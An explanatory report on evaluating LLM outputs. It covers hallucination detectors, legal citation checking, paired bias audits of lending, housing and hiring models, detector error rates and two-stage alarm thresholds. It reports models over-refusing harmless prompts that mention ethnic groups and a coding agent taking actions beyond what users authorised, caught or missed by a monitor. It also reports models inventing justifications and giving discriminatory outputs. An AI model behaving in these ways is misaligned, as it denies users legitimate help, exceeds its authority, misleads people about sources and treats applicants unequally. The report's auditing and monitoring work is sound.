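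Probes work poorly on subjects they weren't trained on. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) trained detectors on one dataset and tested them on others. Both simple probes and more complicated methods performed near chance, even when the two datasets contained similar kinds of questions. A probe trained on general trivia would probably be poor at detecting false mortgage answers, so the broker would need his own set of labelled mortgage answers.

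It is also unclear how much a probe adds to the model's own word probabilities. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested seven models and found that output-based confidence measures beat probes in every model with more than 410 million parameters. They conclude that a probe's real advantage is that it can raise a flag before the model writes anything. Using the probe to push the model towards correct answers failed in all seven.

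### How the methods compare

Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets, giving every detector the same answers to judge. The table shows the lowest and highest AUROC for five of them across four models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters:

| Method | What it uses | Answering questions | Summarising | Mathematics | Writing code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The model's own rating of its answer | 62–68% | 51–56% | 54–66% | 54–61% |
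| SelfCheckGPT | Whether other samples support the answer | 63–74% | 59–70% | 61–81% | 55–63% |
| Semantic entropy | Variation in meaning between samples | 59–66% | 52–56% | 51–62% | 57–67% |
| Perplexity | How improbable the model found its own words | 67–76% | 54–64% | 63–78% | 54–68% |
| SAPLMA | A probe trained on labelled answers | 74–81% | 57–67% | 75–83% | 60–73% |

Asking a model how confident it is takes almost no compute, but the results are poor. Semantic entropy did no better on questions, despite its reputation. Perplexity, which needs only one answer per question, beat semantic entropy on questions with all four models. The test used five samples per question, and ten might have given semantic entropy a better score, but with twice the compute. For a company that can see word probabilities, perplexity is still the better method to try first. A company that can see only text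 could try SelfCheckGPT, which also beat semantic entropy on questions with every model.

SAPLMA outperformed the other methods because the test favoured it. Li and colleagues split each dataset into training and test parts, so SAPLMA's probe had been trained on similar questions, while semantic entropy and perplexity had no training. SAPLMA's lead would probably shrink or disappear on subjects the probe wasn't trained on.

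Detectors that use a model's activations don't always work well. Neither MIND nor CCS needs labelled answers, but MIND scored 75% to 78% on questions and CCS only 54% to 62%. Performance also depends heavily on the task. SAPLMA scored 86% to 93% at spotting faulty tool calls but at most 67% on summaries. GPT-4o-mini labelled which answers were hallucinations, so some of the labels are probably wrong.

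These scores are too low for a company to rely on any of the methods alone. The methods are more useful for choosing which answers to look up.

### Looking up a legal citation

Looking up a claim works best when a reliable record exists and the claim points to a particular entry in it. The broker could search a register of federal programmes for the Hearthside Loan. Legal citations are even better suited to lookup because each gives a volume and page.

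Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, describes an error from a real court filing. The filing attributed the words "Counsel must take affirmative steps to monitor compliance" to *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg LLC*, 217 F.R.D. 309, 322 (S.D.N.Y. 2003). The case starts on page 309 of volume 217 of a series called Federal Rules Decisions, and the quotation is supposedly on page 322. Checking the citation takes four steps:

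| Question | What can answer it | Result for *Zubulake* |
|---|---|---|
| Does the case exist? | A case database | Yes |
| Does the quotation appear in it? | A text search of the opinion | No |
| Does the case support the point? | Someone who reads the opinion | Needs judgement, because related opinions discuss a similar duty |
| Is it still good law? | A citator, which tracks how later courts treated a case, and then a lawyer | Needs a separate search |

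A database can answer the first question if its coverage is good. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes a free service from the non-profit Free Law Project that checks citations against more than 18 million in its CourtListener database. The software should also compare the case name. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, give the example of "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348". That volume and page lead to a real case, but it is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

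A case that is missing from a database isn't necessarily fake. In the test by Liu and colleagues, CourtListener returned nothing for 132 genuine citations. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of these as hallucinations, while GPT-5 searched other sources more often and flagged 25.0%. A checker should therefore report "not found" separately from "found, but under another name".

Ordinary text search is the right tool for checking quotations, if it allows for line breaks, omitted words and scanning errors. A language model can miss a misquotation that keeps the meaning, such as "resides within those exclusions" for "falls within those carve-outs". But the search needs the full opinion, and checking the cited page requires a copy with page numbers, which many free copies lack.

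Citators cover only part of the fourth question. They can show that a higher court reversed a decision, but a lawyer may have to work out whether the reversal affects the point in the brief. Commercial citators require a subscription. Hicks reports that Free Law Project is building a free one and testing it against examples that more than 80 volunteer legal experts helped label.

### Does the case support the point?

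Whether a cited authority supports the point is the hardest of the four questions to answer, and it matters more as invented cases become easier to catch. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations. In 933 of them (42%), someone had cited a real authority for a point it didn't support.

Verma altered citations in court opinions and legal briefs and tested whether models could detect the errors. Some altered citations pointed to an unrelated case and others to the wrong page of the right case. The models received the text of the cited page or document. Across 14 model configurations, recall was 93% to 100% for unrelated cases. For wrong pages, it was 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs.

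The models often accepted a page because it was on the right topic. In one example, the correct citation led to a page about reading statements in context, but the altered one led to a page about competition between Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 accepted the altered citation and wrote that the page "explicitly says" something that wasn't there. About two-thirds of the missed errors that Verma examined came with an invented reason like this, so a lawyer needs to open the page to check a model's explanation.

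A text search would have caught many of these misses without any legal reasoning. When GPT-5 wrongly accepted a citation containing a quotation, the quoted words were absent from the page 92% of the time.

Telling the models to check the exact page helped them catch more wrong pages, but it also made them flag more correct citations. On court opinions, GPT-5's recall for wrong pages rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, and its false-positive rate rose from 11.6% to 16.9%. Suppose a brief has 100 citations and five have the wrong page. At the higher rates, GPT-5 would catch three or four of the five and wrongly flag about 16 of the other 95. A lawyer could manage a list of that length, but would still need to read the pages that GPT-5 accepted.

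The test may be slightly harsh, because some altered citations could still support the point by chance. Legal analysts agreed with 84% to 88% of the labels in a small sample. The test also simplifies the legal question. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that support also depends on matters such as the jurisdiction, the date and the stage of the case. For example, a Texas decision can state the exact rule a lawyer needs but not bind a court in Ohio.

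Models also tend to choose a legal authority when none fits. Demir gave models passages from court opinions and asked which of several holdings (the rules that courts decided) the passage was citing. In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, Demir replaced the correct holding, so the right response was "none of these". Six text-generating models picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those items.

Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text, did so in 30%. But Jev also chose "none" for 26% of the items that had a correct holding, compared with less than 8% for each text-generating model. Jev made about 130 fewer wrong picks than Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most cautious of those six, where no holding was correct, but it wrongly rejected at least 660 more items that had a correct one. That could be a good trade for a court filing, where a wrong citation may lead to sanctions, but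 a poor one for early research.

### Letting an agent do the checking

An agent can combine these steps by searching databases, opening opinions and comparing quotations. Liu and colleagues tested this on excerpts with deliberately added errors. GPT-5 found 58.2% of the errors without search tools and 84.4% with them, but only 40.8% of its flags with the tools were correct. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, found fewer errors (62.8%), but 76.1% of its flags were correct.

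With search tools, GPT-5 found 95.2% of altered quotations, 83.2% of misrepresented cases and 52.8% of wrong page numbers. Missing data partly explains the low score on page numbers, since 19.9% of the opinions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. It can't fully explain the result, because the models in Verma's test were given the page and still missed many errors.

Time is another limit. GPT-5 took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt, and half of the excerpts had no more than two citations. The longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected had more than 1,000 citations, so checking it at that pace would take several thousand steps. If ordinary software ran the database and quotation checks first, the agent would have fewer citations to investigate.

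### Error rates of legal research tools

Liu and colleagues also measured how often ChatGPT's free default models invented citations when asked to draft legal documents. The rate fell from around 25% for early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. These figures count only citations in which the case didn't exist or had the wrong name, so the full error rates were higher. They don't cover the models released in 2026.

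Specialist legal tools search a legal database before answering, which reduces invented cases but leaves other errors. The best-known study of them, *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), found that Lexis+ AI answered 65% of questions accurately and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research 42%. Those figures are now mainly of historical interest. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* notes that the study predates Lexis's release of Protégé in January 2025 and Westlaw's release of CoCounsel in August 2025.

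Vals AI's *VLAIR* tested newer products on 200 questions in July 2025. Lawyers and law librarians marked the answers without knowing which product had written them. Three specialist tools, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, were 78% to 81% accurate, and ChatGPT was 80% accurate. The specialist tools scored an average of six points higher than ChatGPT for citing suitable sources. Scores were 14 points lower on average for questions about more than one jurisdiction. But Vals AI let companies withdraw before publication, and at least one participant was its customer. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders were missing.

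In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested the market leaders, Westlaw AI and Lexis+ AI, on the narrower task of answering 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law across the 50 US states. Westlaw AI was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%, while random guessing would average 50%. The two tools erred in opposite directions, with half of Westlaw AI's "yes" answers wrong and Lexis+ AI finding only 29% of the provisions that existed.

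STARA, a research tool that some of the researchers had helped develop, was 83% accurate. Its score rose to 92% after the researchers found that government lawyers had left real provisions out of the answer key and corrected for the omissions. They made these corrections only for STARA, so the commercial tools' scores may also be somewhat too low. Westlaw limited each query to 300 characters, so the researchers had to shorten the background they supplied.

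These results don't show how often errors reach a court, and they don't give a general error rate for either product, because surveying 50 states is much harder than finding one well-known case. But in April 2026 a US federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, according to beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?*. A law firm that buys a specialist tool still has to check the tool's citations.

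## Detecting biased outputs

Checking an answer against a source can't reveal most bias, because a biased answer may be accurate. For example, a lender's assistant might write, "Thank you for applying. We can't offer you this loan because the property doesn't provide enough collateral." The letter is polite and gives an ordinary reason. It may be discriminatory if the assistant approves someone with the same finances in a different neighbourhood, but nothing in the text shows this.

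A classifier or an LLM judge can flag slurs, insults and crude stereotypes because they appear in the text itself. Detecting unequal treatment requires a comparison, either between two versions of one case or between groups of customers. *Bias Ahead* (2026) adds that unfairness can lie in tone, framing or omissions, which standard fairness measures don't capture. For example, an assistant might mention a fee waiver to one customer but not to another, and each answer would look complete on its own.

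### How a paired test works

In a paired test, the tester sends the system two versions of the same case and compares the results. Approvals and denials are easy to count. With free text, the tester first has to choose something countable, such as whether the reply mentions a fee waiver.

Suppose a lender tests 1,000 pairs of applications. Version A has an address in a mostly Hispanic neighbourhood and version B has one in a mostly white neighbourhood:

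| | Denies version B | Approves version B |
|---|---|---|
| Denies version A | 260 | 140 |
| Approves version A | 60 | 540 |

The assistant denies 400 applications in version A and 320 in version B, a gap of 8 percentage points. McNemar's test estimates how easily chance could produce such a gap. It ignores the 800 pairs in which both versions got the same decision. If the neighbourhood made no difference, the other 200 pairs should split roughly evenly, with about 100 on each side. The statistic measures how far the real split is from that:

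(140 − 60)² / (140 + 60) = 6,400 / 200 = 32

If there were no real difference, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so 32 is very strong evidence of a difference. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 5.3 to 10.7 points. With only 100 pairs in the same proportions, the split would be 14 to 6 and the statistic 3.2, so the same 8-point gap would not be significant at the usual 5% level.

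The neighbourhood can affect decisions even when the statistic is zero. If 150 pairs flipped in each direction, the gap would be zero, but the address might have changed the decision in all 300. The model might also be inconsistent. To tell which, the tester should also send some identical applications twice and count how often the decision changes.

Randomness also limits paired testing in live use. A screening layer could resend each message without any mention of the customer's ethnicity and compare the two replies, but a single difference is weak evidence of bias because replies to identical messages can also differ.

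Testing many groups also raises the chance of a false finding. With 15 independent comparisons at the 5% level, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^15, or about 54%. Researchers therefore often apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among the results they report as significant.

### The 2026 mortgage audit

In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran paired tests on home loan applications that US lenders had denied in 2023, all from census tracts (small areas used for official statistics) with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. They made a second version of each application using figures from a mostly white tract in the same metropolitan area with a similar income level. They changed only the tract's relative income and minority share, keeping the applicant's income, debts, loan amount and loan-to-value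 ratio the same.

This produced 8,373 pairs in five states. Four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters judged both versions under four prompts, for a total of 8,373 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 267,936 evaluations. Each model had to approve or deny the loan and, if it denied it, choose from nine standard reasons. The researchers analysed 15 combinations of state and group. With no anti-bias instruction, the results were:

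| Model | Average gap in denial rates | Combinations with significantly more denials in the minority version | Combinations with significantly more reasons in the minority version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 points | 15 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 points | 13 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 points | 11 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.6 points | 2 of 15 | 12 of 15 |

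The largest gap was 20.6 percentage points, for applications from Hispanic areas of New York, where Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of the minority versions and 34.0% of the white versions. The finance-trained Llama model did only somewhat better than the general one.

Mistral would have come close to passing an audit of decisions alone. But when it denied both versions of an application from a Hispanic area of New York, it gave an average of 3.47 reasons for the minority version and 2.56 for the white version. It cited "other" in 51.3% of the minority versions and 7.7% of the white ones. An applicant can dispute a debt ratio or pay off a loan to improve it, but "other" doesn't tell them what to dispute or improve. Regulation B also requires lenders to give specific reasons for a denial.

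Some of the reasons had no basis in the application. For Black areas of Georgia, the finance-trained model cited credit history in 52.6% of minority versions and 45.9% of white versions, although the prompt contained no credit history. A grounding check could catch that error in a single answer. Llama-3.1-8B cited collateral more often in minority versions even though the loan-to-value ratio was identical. That bias would be harder to catch this way, because a high ratio can be a genuine reason for denial.

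The audit tested only small models, and a lender would more likely use a larger one. It also used only applications that lenders had already denied, so the gaps may not apply to ordinary applicants and could well be smaller for people with strong finances. In an earlier mortgage experiment, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024) found a Black–white approval gap of 13.3 points for applicants with low credit scores and 8.5 points for those with average scores.

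The researchers also put the neighbourhood's minority share directly into the prompt. A lender could delete that line, and the audit doesn't show whether the models would infer the minority share from an address. The prompt had no credit score or savings, which may have given the neighbourhood figures more influence. Because the researchers matched tract incomes only to within 10%, a small part of the gap could reflect income differences between the tracts.

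### Telling the model to be fair

The cheapest remedy is an extra instruction in the prompt. Agarwal and colleagues tried three. One told the model to obey the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, another told it to ignore neighbourhood characteristics, and the last told it to act as a fair lending examiner. The table shows the average gap in denial rates, in percentage points:

| Extra instruction | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-Open-Finance-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
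|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 8.8 | 4.1 | 0.6 |
| Obey the law | 10.3 | 9.2 | 6.8 | 0.7 |
| Ignore the neighbourhood | 5.6 | 8.2 | 4.6 | 0.1 |
| Act as an examiner | 14.1 | 9.7 | 3.8 | 1.8 |

No instruction reduced the gap in all four models. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to ignore the neighbourhood halved its gap, but in 10 of the 15 combinations the model then began citing credit history more often in minority versions.

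When told to obey the law, Qwen gave fewer reasons in the minority versions for Black areas of Illinois than in the white versions (an average of 4.39, compared with 5.21). But it cited "other" in 68.1% of the minority versions and 41.7% of the white ones, so an auditor who only counted the reasons could mistake the lower number for an improvement.

Bowen and colleagues reduced bias much more with a simpler instruction. They added a stated race to real loan applications and found that Black applicants needed credit scores about 52 points higher than white applicants for the same approval rate. Telling the model to "use no bias" eliminated the average approval gap and cut the gap in recommended interest rates from 0.35 to 0.14 percentage points. The instruction may have worked better because a stated race is easy for a model to identify and disregard. The choice of model may also explain the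 difference, since Bowen and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo as their baseline. Agarwal and colleagues also used one fixed chat format for all their prompts instead of each model's own, which could have weakened their instructions.

An anti-bias instruction that works in a simple test can fail in a realistic one. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models to screen job applicants. With short prompts and an anti-bias instruction, the models showed little bias. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a real company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates. A tester who looked only for bias against those groups would have missed these gaps. The models justified their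 decisions in neutral terms, so their written reasoning didn't reveal the bias.

Karvonen and Marks had more success editing the models' internal activity. They averaged the activations for examples from each of two groups and used the difference between the averages to find a direction associated with race or gender. As the model processed each application, they moved its activations to the midpoint along that direction. Gaps between groups usually fell below 1 point and never exceeded 2.5. Like the probes used to detect hallucinations, this method requires access to the model's activations. A company that rents its model can still test its anti-bias instruction inside the complete prompt it uses with customers.

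*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested two other prompts for hiring decisions, one asking the model to explain its reasoning and one encouraging diversity. Neither consistently reduced bias.

### Steering in housing advice

The zip code study described at the start, the National Fair Housing Alliance's 2026 audit by Samad and colleagues, tested seven models using four buyer identities (Black, Hispanic, white and unspecified), four cities and nine prompt conditions. One condition gave only the identity, four added a housing preference, and four added both a preference and an instruction to infer the buyer's priorities. The audit ran each combination 20 times, which produced 2,880 data points per model and 20,160 in total.

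The researchers calculated how often each model recommended each zip code to a given group, then correlated that with the group's share of the residents. A positive correlation means the model tended to recommend areas where more of the buyer's own group lived, and a negative one means the opposite. These are some of the statistically significant results:

| Buyer and city | Identity only | With a housing preference |
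|---|---|---|
| Black, Los Angeles | Mistral 0.90, GPT-4o 0.60, Claude 0.57 | Gemini 0.58, Claude 0.42 |
| Black, Houston | Claude 0.55 | Llama −0.24, Grok −0.41 |
| Hispanic, New York | Mistral 0.62, Grok 0.40 | DeepSeek −0.38, Grok −0.41 |
| Hispanic, Los Angeles | GPT-4o 0.58, Claude 0.56 | None |

Grok steered Hispanic buyers in New York towards Hispanic areas when given only their ethnicity, but away from those areas when also given the kind of home they wanted. Outside Houston, a preference for a fixed budget and a short commute tended not to produce steering, but in Chicago a family's wish for safety and community did. A broker in Houston therefore can't rely on a test from Chicago, or on one that omits what buyers normally ask for.

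A correlation for one group is weaker evidence than a direct comparison between groups. A model that sent every buyer to the same mostly white zip codes would show a positive correlation for white buyers, even though it treated everyone alike. The different recommendations to Black and other families in Chicago are therefore more convincing. Chance probably explains some of the other entries. Four cities, three groups, three prompt types and seven models allow 252 correlations, of which about 13 would look significant by chance. The study lists 63, so chance can't explain the whole pattern.

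Because the models date from 2024 and early 2025, the study is more useful as a guide to testing than as a description of current assistants.

*Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (Lo, 2026) tested newer models, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, in September. Lo invented 150 New York renters, each with a budget, a minimum number of bedrooms and a maximum commute. For each renter, the models received 120 real listings and had to recommend five. The request came with no name, a white-sounding name, a Black-sounding name or a mention of a housing voucher, while the listings and their order stayed the same.

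Of 48 comparisons between these versions, 47 found no significant difference. In the other, mentioning a voucher led Claude to recommend slightly cheaper flats, which probably helps the renter. Repeating the same question changed the results more than changing the identity did.

This is encouraging but doesn't establish equal treatment. Lo estimates that the main test would very likely have detected a difference of more than about $350 a month in the rent of recommended flats, but not one of $50. To show that any difference is negligible, a tester needs an equivalence test, which involves deciding in advance what difference would be too small to matter, say $50, and checking whether the whole confidence interval lies between −$50 and +$50. Lo did this to test whether clearer instructions produced cheaper recommendations, but not to test the effect of identity.

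The improvement over the earlier audit may come from better models, but Lo's task also gave less opportunity for steering. The models ranked listings they were given, while those in the earlier audit chose areas based on what they had learned in training. Lo's result is therefore more reassuring for a broker whose assistant ranks matching properties than for one whose assistant suggests where to look.

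### Names, dialects and other stand-ins

Lo signalled race through names, which may be a weak test. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of signalling race: a first name, a dialect, an earlier conversation and a direct statement. The study used 14.8 million prompts asking three models for medical, salary or legal advice, in cases where race should not affect the answer.

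Each signal's effect was measured by comparing answers to the same prompts with and without the signal. Signals of the same type changed the answers in almost the same way whether they indicated a Black user or a white user, with a correlation of about 0.98. When different types of signal indicated the same group, the correlation was only about 0.66. The type of signal therefore affected the answers more than the group did.

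Dialect and direct statements of race often produced an average difference between the answers given to Black and white users, while names and earlier conversations usually produced little or none. For GPT-5.2's legal advice, some signals suggested that Black users got more favourable answers and others suggested the opposite, so an auditor who tested only one signal could have reported bias in either direction.

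Part of the dialect effect may be a reaction to grammar rather than race. The distinction matters for diagnosing the cause, but a customer who gets worse advice because of how she writes is harmed either way. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) suggests that training a model to behave acceptably may suppress its response to a stated race but not its response to dialect.

Stand-ins for race can also remain in anonymised applications. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a university's alumni group to anonymised CVs. Models treated candidates differently depending on whether the university was historically Black, such as Howard, or mostly white, such as Georgetown. A university may also signal prestige or region, but the edit that removed race from the models' activations significantly reduced the difference. Deleting names is therefore not enough to make a system blind to race. A sensible test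 for the mortgage broker would use several signals that his customers give, such as names, addresses, dialect and remarks about family.

### Choosing a fairness measure

Paired tests measure whether a system treats the same case differently. They miss neutral rules that affect groups unequally, as the earlier example of loans under $150,000 showed. A system can also pass them while serving everyone badly. In Lo's study, for 39% of the main model's recommendations under the simplest prompt, the same list included another listing that was at least as good on rent, commute and bedrooms and better on at least one of them.

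Other measures compare real groups of customers, and these measures can conflict. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and 800 in the first group and 600 in the second would repay it. A lender that predicted this perfectly would have equal error rates of zero, but it would approve 80% of the first group and 60% of the second. To approve 70% of each, it would have to reject 100 people in the first group who would repay and lend to 100 in the second who wouldn't. When repayment rates differ between groups, no system can have both equal approval rates and equal error rates unless its decisions are no better than chance.

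| Measure | What the company needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Same treatment of paired cases | Test cases and a suitable stand-in | Misses neutral rules with unequal effects |
| Equal approval rates | Customers' groups | Gaps may reflect differences in finances |
| Equal error rates | Customers' groups and the right decision in each case | Nobody learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid |

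In 2023, US lenders denied 16.6% of Black applicants for conventional home purchase loans and 5.8% of non-Hispanic white applicants, according to federal figures cited by Agarwal and colleagues. That gap alone doesn't show how much comes from unequal treatment. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (2024), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, found that differences in applicants' observable risk explained most of the racial gap in denials. The remaining gap was 1 to 2 percentage points, some of which came from risk factors missing from the data. Lower credit scores may reflect past discrimination, so adjusting for them can hide a disparity some people would want to measure.

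Another check is whether repayment records justify a gap in recommended interest rates. Bowen and colleagues found no significant difference in delinquency between Black and white borrowers in their data. But when they told the models each borrower's race, the models recommended higher interest rates for Black borrowers than for white borrowers of similar credit quality. Differences in risk therefore seem unlikely to explain the gap. Repayment records cover only people who received a loan.

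The first measure is the most useful for the broker's assistant, because the broker wants to know whether a customer's ethnicity changes the advice. A lender that uses an LLM to approve loans should also compare approval rates and, where it can, errors across groups.

### When group data are missing

Many companies don't record their customers' ethnicity, but they can still run paired tests because the tester chooses the characteristics. Comparing real customers is harder. A company can ask customers their ethnicity in a voluntary survey, but those who answer may differ from those who don't. It can also use census data to compare neighbourhoods, though a mostly Hispanic area has residents who aren't Hispanic.

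A company can also estimate each customer's group from a name and address. Mistakes in these estimates usually make a gap between groups look smaller. Suppose an assistant denies 30% of one group and 20% of another, the groups are the same size, and the estimate is right 80% of the time for both. Among customers labelled as the first group, the denial rate will be 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 20% = 28%. Among those labelled as the second, it will be 22%. The company will measure a gap of 6 points instead of 10.

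This calculation assumes that the software's classification errors are unrelated to denials. If it often misclassifies Black customers who live in wealthy, mostly white areas, the group it labels as Black will lose some of its strongest applicants, and the gap could look larger than it is. Companies using these estimates should check them against a sample of customers who have stated their ethnicity. They should also keep the estimates out of the assistant's prompt, since the audits above show that models can produce biased outputs when given such information.

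### Detectors that make unequal errors

A detector can also treat groups unequally. If it wrongly flags messages in one dialect more often, customers who write in that dialect will have more messages blocked. If it misses more abuse in one language, customers who use that language will get less protection.

The best-documented example is African American English. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) cites a 2019 study which found that tweets in this dialect were up to twice as likely as others to be labelled offensive. Human labelling was part of the cause, since annotators marked fewer tweets as offensive when they were told the likely dialect. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) found a similar problem in emotion-detection software, which produced more false positives for anger and disgust on text in this dialect. A bank that uses such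 software to identify angry customers could wrongly flag many calm customers who write in this dialect.

Models can also refuse harmless requests because the requests mention a group. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.52% of those that mentioned Latino people.

Sabadin and colleagues tested five open detectors in eleven languages. They used harmless sentences that resembled hate speech, such as replies condemning it, and hateful sentences without slurs or swearing. The table shows two of the detectors in four languages:

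| Language | Qwen3Guard-8B: harmless text flagged | Qwen3Guard-8B: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless text flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| Spanish | 30.5% | 9.3% | 63.5% | 4.3% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

Both detectors missed far more hate in Hindi than in English, even though their false-positive rates were lowest in Hindi. A detector that recognises very little will also raise few false alarms, so a company has to compare both recall and false-positive rates for each language.

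The harmless sentences were deliberately difficult, so the false-positive rates would be lower on ordinary messages. The detectors were also designed for a different task, judging requests to an LLM. Two of the three researchers work for Tuteliq, a company that builds safety systems, though they didn't test its product. A joint exercise in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found a smaller problem in the models' own safeguards, which tended to be slightly weaker in other languages than in English.

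Small samples exaggerate these differences. Sabadin and colleagues calculated that if a detector had the same 10% error rate in ten languages, a test with 100 examples per language would show an average gap of 9.2 points between the best and worst languages. With 800 examples per language, the average gap would be 3.3 points. They estimate that a company needs about 200 examples per language to reliably detect that one language's error rate is 10 points higher than the rest, and about 800 to detect a difference of 5 points. These sample sizes apply separately to harmless and harmful examples.

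Paired tests also work on detectors. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, filled each of 421 sentence templates with seven groups, including women, Muslims and disabled people. All four LLM detectors they tested had an overall balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on hateful text and accuracy on harmless text) above 95%. But two missed hateful sentences about women more often than the same sentences about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. These two tended to explain a sentence such as "I really can't stand women like you" as dislike of one person, while treating the same words about another group as hate.

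The detectors also seemed to flag harmless sentences about some groups more often, but most of that difference disappeared when the swap made the sentences identical except for the group. The difference came mainly from slurs that members of a group use among themselves, which the benchmark included for only some groups.

Wang and Song then added a written definition of hate speech that listed sex as a protected characteristic. The definition didn't close the gap for women, and one detector missed more hate against immigrants, whom the definition didn't mention. A company that rewrites a runtime policy to fix errors for one group therefore needs to repeat the swap test for every group.

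## Setting alarm thresholds and combining checks

Every detector makes mistakes, so a company has to decide how many false alarms it will accept for each violation caught. The mortgage broker's detector, with 90% recall and a 2% false-positive rate, had a precision of 31% when 1% of replies were violations. Suppose a bank buys the same detector for an assistant that sends 100,000 answers a day, of which 500 (0.5%) are violations:

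Correct flags = 0.90 × 500 = 450

False flags = 0.02 × 99,500 = 1,990

Precision = 450 / (450 + 1,990) ≈ 18%

More than four in five flags are now wrong, because acceptable answers outnumber violations by 199 to 1. Catching all 500 violations would raise precision only to 20%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.2% would raise it to 69%.

A false alarm rate of 2% is realistic for current detectors. In *PGuard* (2026), versions of a new detector stopped an average of 2.3% to 2.8% of responses and 3.7% to 5.1% of queries in real harmless traffic. *Exstill* (2026) reports a much lower rate for Anthropic's screening system, which refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month. However, a bank's compliance rules may be harder to judge than the harms that system looks for.

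### Adding a second check

The bank could run a slower, more careful check on the 2,440 flagged answers. Suppose this check confirms 95% of the real violations it receives and 10% of the false alarms:

| | First check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Violations flagged | 450 | About 428 |
| False alarms | 1,990 | 199 |
| Precision | 18% | 68% |
| Overall recall | 90% | 85.5% |
| Violations missed | 50 | About 72 |

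The number of flags falls from 2,440 to about 627, but the bank misses another 22 or 23 violations a day. The second check can only remove flags, so it never recovers the 50 violations that the first one missed.

This arrangement adds little delay on average. In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026), a detector that wrote out arguments for and against flagging took 0.664 seconds per item, compared with 0.067 for one that didn't reason. Using the fast detector on everything and the slow one on the flagged 2.4% would average about 0.083 seconds per answer, although customers whose answers were flagged would wait 0.73 seconds. In *Persona Guardrail* (2026), Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues cite delay as a reason not to run a large reasoning model on every request to Uber's customer-facing assistants.

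Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports results for a two-stage check on the actions of its coding agent. The first stage gives a yes-or-no verdict, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the same model checks the action again with written reasoning. On 10,000 real actions, adding the second stage cut the false-positive rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. On 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, it raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. With so few examples, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

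### Errors that both checks share

The bank's 68% precision depends on the second check confirming only 10% of the first one's false alarms. A vendor would normally measure a false-positive rate on ordinary answers, but the only compliant answers that reach the second check are those the first has wrongly flagged. Both checks might wrongly flag a sentence such as "no lender can promise guaranteed approval". If the second check confirmed 40% of the false alarms, 796 would remain and precision would fall to 35%.

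*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) found that two different kinds of judge often make the same mistakes. The study compared Jev, which returns probabilities instead of text, with three LLM judges at marking essays, chatbot replies and other texts against written criteria. On the cases where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96% of the LLM verdicts matched its answer, compared with the 50% expected if their errors were independent. Passing Jev's uncertain verdicts to an LLM judge saved money but was at most 2.7 points more accurate than the best single judge, even with the thresholds chosen in hindsight. Some of the overlap may come from questionable human labels, and judges may share fewer errors on clear-cut rules.

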